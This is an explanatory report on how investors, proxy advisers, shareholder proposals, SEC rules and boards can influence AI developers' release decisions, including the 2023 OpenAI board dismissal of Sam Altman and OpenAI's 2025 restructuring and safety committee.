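The best-known guidelines for investors began with the United Nations. In 2005 Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked some of the world's largest institutional investors to develop a voluntary set. According to IPE's *Outstanding Industry Contribution 2017* (2017), a group of 20 from institutions in 12 countries worked on it with 70 experts, and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) appeared in 2006. PRI is also the name of the organization that promotes them. Investors who sign commit themselves to six things:

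1. Consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose investments.
2. Be active owners and apply ESG issues in their ownership policies.
3. Seek appropriate disclosure on ESG issues from companies.
4. Promote the Principles in the investment industry.
5. Work together to apply them more effectively.
6. Report on their own progress.

By 2017, signatories to the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) handled most of the world's professionally managed money. That year PRI published *A Blueprint for Responsible Investment*, a ten-year plan with nine priorities. Five concern investors themselves and include helping them use their votes and act together. Two concern financial markets and include improving company data. The last two are climate action and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

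Two commitments in the Blueprint could matter for AI. PRI promised to set a minimum standard for signatories and to remove any that still fell short after two years. It also aimed to establish that a pension fund's responsibilities to its members extend beyond risk and return to "decisions that benefit the world beneficiaries live in". A fund that accepted this could oppose the release of a dangerous AI system even if it expected to profit from it.

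The Blueprint has no guidance on AI, and mentions technological disruption only as something that might affect PRI's own work. Its figures on climate change suggest that investors can sign PRI's principles without acting on them. Signatories repeatedly named climate as their most important ESG issue, yet only 10% of investment managers and 11% of asset owners (such as pension funds) had built it into how they divided their money among types of asset. They have probably not moved faster on AI.

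### What investors ask of boards

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has published some of the most detailed expectations on AI. It launched them in August 2023, when the fund was worth $1.4 trillion and owned shares in 9,200 companies. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, hold the board accountable for how a company develops and uses AI. They want directors to:

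- have expertise and resources in proportion to the company's exposure to AI risk
- oversee company policies that follow international standards, including the OECD AI Principles
- weigh competitive deployment against risks to people and wider society, as well as to the business

Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems. They should study what would happen if a system failed, and put extra controls on any that could pose particularly severe risks. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho say that companies that develop AI have a particular responsibility, and support international regulation and clear liability rules.

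The Norwegian fund wants independent verification and regular audits of AI systems, guidelines and risk management. On this point it goes well beyond the G20/OECD Principles, which require no outside check of safety tests. In the example, an outside auditor might discover whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 0.2%. But the fund names no level of risk at which a company should stop, so a board could meet every expectation and still approve the release.

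The fund is also enthusiastic about AI. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told Reuters that AI could greatly increase productivity and that companies ignoring it would prove to be "complete morons" (*Norway wealth fund to firms*, 2023). A year later, the fund told companies that their boards needed more competence in AI (SweetCrudeReports, *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says*, 2024).

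The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), written with the manager of Canada's national pension fund, is aimed at investors more than boards. It argues that large investors "can and should exercise the influence afforded by their capital" to promote responsible AI in their portfolios, among their investment partners and more widely. It calls for AI that is safe, fair and transparent, among other qualities. Its argument that responsible AI can "help drive value" is persuasive when safety and profit coincide, but gives investors little help when the two conflict.

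More recent demands have been narrower. In June 2026, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, and the Norwegian fund backed them (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Because the request concerns how Alphabet supervises its customers, an answer would reveal little about how the company decides that a model is safe.

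Many investors also take advice from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. In its US guidelines for 2025, Glass Lewis added that it might recommend votes against directors if poor oversight of AI had caused material harm to shareholders. This policy doesn't cover harm to anyone else, and it applies only after the harm has occurred.

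*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that an investor could put to any developer. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check? An acceptable answer includes a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. These questions would be harder to satisfy with a policy document than the Norwegian fund's expectations. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues at first ask only for published answers, and they doubt that capital will slow developers down, since investors have so far "priced speed, not risk".

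### Would a universal owner oppose the release?

Universal owners have the strongest financial reason to restrain an AI developer. In PRI's words, they "effectively own a slice of the overall markets", so they bear some of the harm that one company does to others.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every other listed company, and those companies would bear the $1.5 trillion of harm that the developer's shareholders do not. In billions of dollars, the fund can expect:

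- From the developer: 5% × 5 = a gain of 0.25
- From the other companies: 5% × 1% × 1,500 = a loss of 0.75
- In total: a loss of 0.5

The fund should therefore want the board to withhold the model, as it would at any probability of disaster above 0.5%, the same threshold as for society as a whole. This holds whatever percentage the fund owns, as long as it owns the same percentage of the developer as of everything else. A fund that owned 15% of the developer and 5% of everything else would break even, so large early investors in an AI company are poor candidates for the role.

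The assumption about who bears the harm is generous, because much of the damage from an AI disaster could fall on people, governments and private businesses. A model that killed many people but left most companies' profits intact would barely affect this calculation.

AI's benefits could also change the result. If the model raised other listed companies' profits by $10 billion, the fund's share would be $0.5 billion, enough to cancel its expected loss. Tangen's enthusiasm makes sense, since a universal owner shares in the productivity gains as well as the harm. Because its interest is in the combined effect, a fund that expects very large gains may tolerate risks that other people would not.

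Campaigning also costs money. Withholding the model is worth an expected $10 billion to the owners of all these companies combined. The fund with a 5% stake in them would get $0.5 billion of that, so it could sensibly spend $1 million on a campaign that raised the chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points. A fund with a 0.01% stake would get just $1 million even if success were certain, so it would do better to let the larger fund pay. Free riding is therefore a serious problem among small investors, but the largest have less excuse for it.

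Index fund managers have little financial incentive to act as universal owners, even though their funds seem suited to the role because they buy every company in a market index. The managers cast the votes, but they mostly invest other people's money. A manager charging 0.05% a year would earn about $250,000 a year in fees on the $0.5 billion it saved its clients, which would pay for very little work on AI safety. If 50 people did the stewardship for a portfolio as wide as the Norwegian fund's, each would cover about 180 companies.

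Managers also have to keep clients who disagree about whether they should press companies on social harm, and US politicians have taken both sides. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025) found that average support for environmental and social proposals, excluding those from conservative campaigners, fell for a fourth year, from 19.7% in 2024 to 14.8% in 2025. It also found that ISS backed only 12% of environmental and social proposals, down from more than half the year before. Political pressure may explain only part of this decline, but the decline gives managers little reason to lead a campaign on AI.

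A universal owner can't instruct the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation to protect the owner's other investments, because directors must serve the corporation's own long-term value. Instead, the owner can vote for more cautious directors.

### The votes at the largest technology companies

According to Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 4* (2026), shareholder proposals on AI first appeared in the 2024 season. In 2026 the firm reviewed 11 of them, ten at US companies and one at Shopify in Canada. They covered topics such as training data, biased models, false information, jobs and the climate effects of data centers. None won a majority, and average support was 8.9%. Shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 24% support in the first half of the year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026).

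That comparison exaggerates how unpopular the AI proposals were, because many of them were at companies with unequal voting rights. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares that carry ten votes each. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft give every share one vote.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the June ballot, estimates that a proposal for one vote per share would have won 96% support without the ten-vote shares, compared with the roughly 31% it received. Those two figures imply that the other shareholders cast about 32% of the votes. If the holders of ten-vote shares also opposed every AI proposal, support among everyone else was about three times the published figure. The table applies this rough correction to three proposals at Alphabet. It seems reasonable to use it for 2025 too, since the equal-voting proposal also won about 31% that year, according to the count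 reproduced on the data site Equibles.

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favor | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on how well its human rights checks detect misuse of AI and cloud services | Over 26% | – |
| Alphabet, 2025 | An outside assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% | 44% |
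| Alphabet, 2025 | A report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | 12.4% | 38% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on meeting climate commitments as AI's energy use grows | 7.4% | 23% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A similar request on climate commitments and data centers | 18.4% | – |

The two climate proposals are the clearest comparison. Amazon's won more than twice the support of Alphabet's, but after the correction Alphabet's did slightly better, so the gap probably came from voting rights rather than investors' views. By these estimates, none of the three proposals at Alphabet would have passed even without the founders' votes.

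The AFL-CIO, a federation of US labor unions, filed the Apple proposal. A coalition of 60 shareholders with about $80 million in stock filed the Microsoft proposal. They evidently did not get the report they wanted, because the request is on the ballot again for December 8, 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) identifies a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, as the lead filer and puts the coalition's holdings at more than $300 million. That is still a tiny fraction of Microsoft's stock, so the result depends on whether large fund managers support the proposal.

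Alphabet's board recommended votes against all ten shareholder proposals in 2026 (Alphabet, 2026), and all of them failed. In an earlier proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, shareholders asked Alphabet to give its audit committee formal oversight of AI, including risks to human rights. Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026) notes that Alphabet set up a new Risk & Compliance Committee in October 2025, but the company had agreed to create such a committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust compliance. Shareholders who filed AI proposals have gained little comparable.

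Most of these proposals would do little to stop a dangerous release even if they passed, because they concern harms that outsiders can already see, such as advertising, surveillance and electricity use. Reports on these harms could still be valuable, and a company used to answering questions about AI may find it harder to refuse later ones. But an investor worried about the 1% chance of disaster would need to ask who can halt a release and whether outsiders have checked the tests.

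SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a new round of shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle about the return the companies earn on AI spending. In the Amazon proposal, SOC Investment Group (2026) cites capital spending of around $220 billion in 2026 and free cash flow of minus $42 billion over the latest twelve months. These proposals may appeal to investors who have no interest in social questions. They could improve or worsen safety, because a company that struggles to justify its spending might build more slowly or might release models sooner to bring in revenue.

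For now, public shareholders can file proposals at only some of the leading AI developers. OpenAI is private, so it has no public shareholders. Anthropic has filed to go public, but its planned structure would give public shareholders almost no control.

### The United States may abolish the proposal rule

Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, lets shareholders put these questions to a vote. It requires a listed company to include a qualifying proposal in the materials it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. The shareholder who filed the proposal therefore doesn't have to pay to contact millions of other shareholders separately.

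A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, an informal assurance that they would not object. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests for the coming season, citing a backlog from that autumn's government shutdown (A&O Shearman, *SEC ends shareholder proposal no action relief process*). On August 14, 2026 they stopped answering altogether (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process*). Companies must still tell the SEC and the filer if they plan to exclude a proposal, but a filer who disagrees now has to persuade the company or go to court.

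*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) counts about 789 shareholder proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. Companies also filed over 100 fewer exclusion notices than the year before, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. But the exclusions fell disproportionately on new and revised proposals. This is bad for AI safety because shareholders would have to write most of the useful proposals on it from scratch.

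On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish its rule on shareholder proposals. SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law, and that many of the original reasons for it have proved unfounded or matter less now. Without the rule, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether shareholders could put a proposal on the ballot. The G20/OECD Principles treat proposing resolutions as a shareholder right, but they do not bind the SEC.

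James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, opposes the change. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) points out that the SEC expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. The saving is negligible for a company that spends $220 billion a year on equipment and buildings. He also cites proxy access, which lets large shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot, as an example of proposals that worked. It spread from 6 companies to about 800. However, proxy access was a reform of shareholders' own rights, and it attracted far more support than any AI proposal has.

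Two smaller changes would make campaigning harder even where a proposal survives. If, at the meeting, a shareholder raised a proposal that was not on the company's ballot, managers could cast other investors' votes on it as they chose unless those investors had ticked a box to prevent this. The SEC would also end the filing of notices of exempt solicitation, in which investors publicly argue for a proposal. The Microsoft coalition filed one in October.

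The comment period closed on November 20, and McRitchie expects that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Companies could still accept proposals voluntarily, and Microsoft has agreed to do so through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). Other boards could decide differently, and they can often change the company's bylaws without asking shareholders.

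## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, its investors had no vote on who sat on its board. A nonprofit with no owners controlled the business, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. They dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

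### A board with a duty to its mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research group. Altman, Elon Musk and the other founders worried that Google, which answers to shareholders, would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from opponents of the later restructuring.

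The founders had underestimated how much computing power they would need. OpenAI came to think that building AGI would take around $10 billion, far more than it could raise in donations. In 2019 it therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) described several safeguards to keep its mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" ahead of profit:

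- The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.
- Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
- Investors and employees could earn only a capped return. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

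Directors of a nonprofit owe care and loyalty to its purpose, because it has no shareholders. OpenAI's charter states that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Confino (2023) quoted this line to explain why Microsoft could invest billions and still be unable to direct the company. The duty was stricter than that of directors of a public benefit corporation, who must balance the public benefit against other interests. OpenAI's directors had to put the mission first and treat profit only as a way to fund it.

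As with a PBC, members of the public could not sue to enforce the duty. Typically only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total by 2024 (The Fletcher School), but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board. Its contract also gave it no right to AGI, which the nonprofit would govern.

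### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of OpenAI's profits came to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion to spend on its mission. If the share came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

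Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post correcting the common belief that all investors had the same multiple, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, though some accounts apply the 100-times cap to it. Under a hypothetical cap of eight times, an investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $8 billion. If that investor's share of profits came to $20 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $12 billion.

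The cap would therefore have shared OpenAI's gains with the public only if the company became extremely profitable. Otherwise, the nonprofit would have received little, because it directly held only about 2% of the equity, according to an estimate in a later update from Not for Private Gain.

The cap could also have made investors less willing to take risks, because an investor who had already reached it would gain nothing from another profitable release and would have no reason to press for a dangerous one. But nobody was close to a cap in 2023, when OpenAI was still spending heavily to grow. Investors and employees therefore had the same reason to want higher profits as at any other startup.

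### The dismissal and the return

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and listed a majority of independent directors among the safeguards. By November the board no longer had that majority. It had shrunk from eight members in 2019 to six, three of whom worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. They needed at least one insider's vote to remove Altman.

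Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had spent about that long gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also confirmed writing a memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026).

On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in the announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit the company.

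By Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters, but the directors refused to reinstate him. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI staff who wanted to join them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among them. Venture capital investors were looking for legal ways to reverse Altman's dismissal, and competitors were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers.

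Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter. The staff complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

The employees also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that staff had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock.

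The directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. According to the reporter Rocket Drew, Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", but the talks soon collapsed over practical obstacles. Sutskever said Toner had suggested the merger, but she publicly disputed this (Marketing AI Institute).

Late on November 21, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon set to proceed again. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman wrote to staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

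Microsoft seems to have influenced the choice of directors for the new board, as well as holding an observer's seat on it. Jurors in 2026 saw texts in which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed possible directors. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Microsoft discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two.

### What the review and the witnesses said

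The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous directors dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

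WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had hurried, had warned no key stakeholders and had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. According to the Daily Journal, Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith.

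Taylor and Summers were awkward choices to oversee the review because both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. After receiving the findings, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and reappointed him as a director. It also added three other directors and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on OpenAI's mission.

Several of the people involved gave more detail in spring 2026, when they testified in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner said that no single event had caused the dismissal and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board "not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that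 we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Murati similarly said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman called himself honest and attributed the dispute partly to "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

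This testimony makes the review's distinction between trust and safety seem less clear. A board learns about danger mostly from its managers, so when directors do not believe what their chief executive tells them, they have a safety problem even if they object to no particular model. McCauley connected the two, saying that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

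Musk's lawyers went further and alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that the allegation was true.

### What the board could not control

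The board's legal position was strong. Investors could consider suing, but they had signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission above their returns. WilmerHale found no abuse of power, and no shareholder could vote the directors out. The directors also had a legitimate complaint by the standards of the G20/OECD Principles, which entitle directors to accurate and timely information.

But the directors could not make people work for OpenAI, or make investors keep buying shares from employees or fund the next model. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

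The directors also could not stop the work by letting the company fail. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the work there under a board with ordinary duties to shareholders and no profit cap or charter. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology if OpenAI had imploded: "It all just doesn't disappear" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The directors may have been right that destroying OpenAI could in principle be consistent with its mission, but in November 2023 it would probably have moved the same researchers to a company with fewer safeguards.

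It is uncertain how many of the signatories would have left. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands, but signing was easy once most colleagues had signed. The Irish Times reported that the directors were at first prepared to test the threat, but they gave in before doing so.

### The amoral drift argument

The Harvard Law Review chapter treats the episode as a likely case of amoral drift, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to raise profits by running the company less scrupulously. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each knows that a single vote will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell. A board that wants to avoid a takeover therefore starts running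 the company less scrupulously before a bidder can.

The chapter argues that the pressure on OpenAI came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI had no dispersed shareholders and no takeover to fear, and it had protected its board from investors but not from these groups. A startup cannot afford to pay cash for scarce engineers and computing power, so it pays partly in equity. Employees on a fixed salary have reason to prefer a stable, cautious employer, but equity gives them a shareholder's appetite for risk. Superstakeholders also have more power than ordinary shareholders because they can cripple the company by leaving.

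The pending share sale fits this argument. An employee whose stake was worth $1 million at the previous valuation of $29 billion could hope to sell it for almost $3 million at the sale's valuation of $86 billion. After the dismissal, some outside investors considered valuing the same equity at zero. Under those conditions, even employees who were neither greedy nor indifferent to safety could want Altman back.

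The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened. The staff's motives are hard to separate, because loyalty to Altman, anger at the directors and concern for their savings would all have led them to act the same way. Drift is also a tendency over years, so the events of one week are weak evidence for it.

### Bad preparation as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They publicly made a serious accusation without giving examples. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning, could not get clear answers afterwards and called the directors' handling of it "amateur city". WIRED reported that Sutskever himself blamed a rushed process, the directors' inexperience and poor legal advice. On this view, the board might have won if it had prepared a written case, chosen a successor who would stand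 by the decision and briefed Microsoft just before the announcement.

Shear's response is a partial test of the two explanations. He had been in the job for only days and presumably had little or no equity to protect, yet he threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Money was probably not the main problem, since the board could not satisfy even the chief executive it had just appointed.

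This explanation fits Murati less well. She knew about Altman's conduct firsthand and shared some of the directors' concerns, so a better written case would have told her little that was new, yet as interim chief executive she pushed to reinstate him. Sutskever's behavior supports parts of both explanations. He voted to dismiss Altman despite having a large financial stake in the company, worth about $7 billion by 2026. He changed sides when the company seemed about to collapse, and testified that he had signed the staff letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

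The revolt was probably so fast and so nearly unanimous because the board had prepared poorly. But the board had no way to survive a revolt because it needed Microsoft's servers and a staff willing to stay, and better preparation would not have changed that. Giving advance notice would also have been risky, since Altman could have used the time to rally support before the vote.

A dispute over safety might be even harder for a board to win. Suppose the directors of the $500 billion developer in the earlier example blocked the release and dismissed a chief executive who kept pushing for it. They would have to persuade employees to give up their share of $10 billion because of a 1% risk that the company's own managers disputed. Their evidence might be test results too dangerous to publish. But some engineers would agree with the directors, and staff can use the same leverage in favor of caution,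 as Google's employees did over Project Maven. The outcome would depend on the staff's beliefs about the risk as well as their financial stake.

### Paying people differently

The chapter proposes changing how AI developers pay for labor and capital. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if accidents occurred, so they would lose less money by being cautious. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has itself drifted from its mission would be a poor judge. The chapter argues that an outside evaluator, similar to Anthropic's trust, would be better. Share awards also usually pay out after about three years, too soon to reflect harm that takes a decade to appear.

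A developer could also pay staff and suppliers with cash borrowed on terms that protect its mission. One type of bond would not need repaying if the company met its social goals. Another would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Both require lenders who will accept a lower return, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few of them to fund companies that need billions.

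According to the Fletcher School, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on the condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business with no profit caps. This is stronger evidence of drift than anything that happened in November 2023, because the investors made their money conditional on removing a safeguard. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

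## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI restructured to raise more money than investors would provide under the profit caps. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, described access to computing power as the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI, according to *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam*. He argued that paying for enough of it could decide whether a company is "driving a lot of this technological change" or is just one of those involved.

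OpenAI's new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. It has no profit caps, but a nonprofit still controls the business. OpenAI had planned to end that control but dropped the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who then obtained 20 written commitments from the company.

### The first plan and its opponents

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would control its own operations. The nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Press reports valued the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion.

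State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorney general of either state could sue to block the restructuring plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, opened a review in October 2024. In December, California's attorney general's office asked how OpenAI would move assets out of a nonprofit whose founding articles had "irrevocably dedicated" them to charity, Johnson reported for CalMatters.

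Elon Musk was suing to stop the conversion, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the charity's assets. In its mid-May reply, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions", but it had already announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC after all. Jennings's office says she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, prompted this change. The two attorneys general negotiated the details with OpenAI until late October, when both agreed not to object.

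### Who owns OpenAI and who chooses its directors

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, which leaves 47% for employees and other investors.

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and not through its 26% stake. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but appoints none of its directors. This is a dual-class structure in which a charity, instead of the founders, holds the controlling shares.

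The terms appear in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that OpenAI and the state signed on October 27. It gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that the PBC's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

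This threat looks modest for now. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% to protect a director, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Still, a director who delayed profitable models might worry about such a vote, and the Foundation's ability to block one will shrink as OpenAI issues new shares.

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that can elect directors. But these protections last only while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares.

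The nonprofit Foundation also lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) and has no special authority over it beyond its powers over directors and safety. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft.

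### Only the mission counts in safety decisions

Directors of an ordinary PBC must balance several interests, but on safety and security OpenAI's PBC directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so the board cannot drop it by changing a policy.

The earlier example of a $500 billion developer shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the release would earn shareholders $10 billion and give users another $10 billion of value beyond what they pay. With a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster, society as a whole breaks even, and a board that balances interests could decide either way. Directors who follow OpenAI's rule must ignore both the shareholders' earnings and the $500 billion that shareholders could lose. In billions of dollars, they are left with:

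- Users: a gain of 10
- People outside the company: 1% × 1,500 = a loss of 15
- In total: a loss of 5

They should therefore refuse the release. On paper, this is a stricter duty than the G20/OECD Principles recommend or Delaware law requires of any other PBC.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, the memorandum does not define a "safety and security" issue, and OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. A decision to release a model early might count as a commercial question unless someone raises a specific danger. Second, Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

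Second, directors can still consider profit by treating it as a means to the mission. They could argue that OpenAI must release quickly to stay ahead of less careful competitors, or that revenue pays for safety research. Neither argument is absurd, and a court would probably hesitate to reject either one if informed directors made it in good faith.

### The power to halt a release

The memorandum gives most of the practical authority over safety to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. The SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so passing the company's own tests does not guarantee a model's release. Under the G20/OECD Principles, by contrast, board committees normally only monitor and advise.

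The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and receives the same information as its directors, including information about safety.

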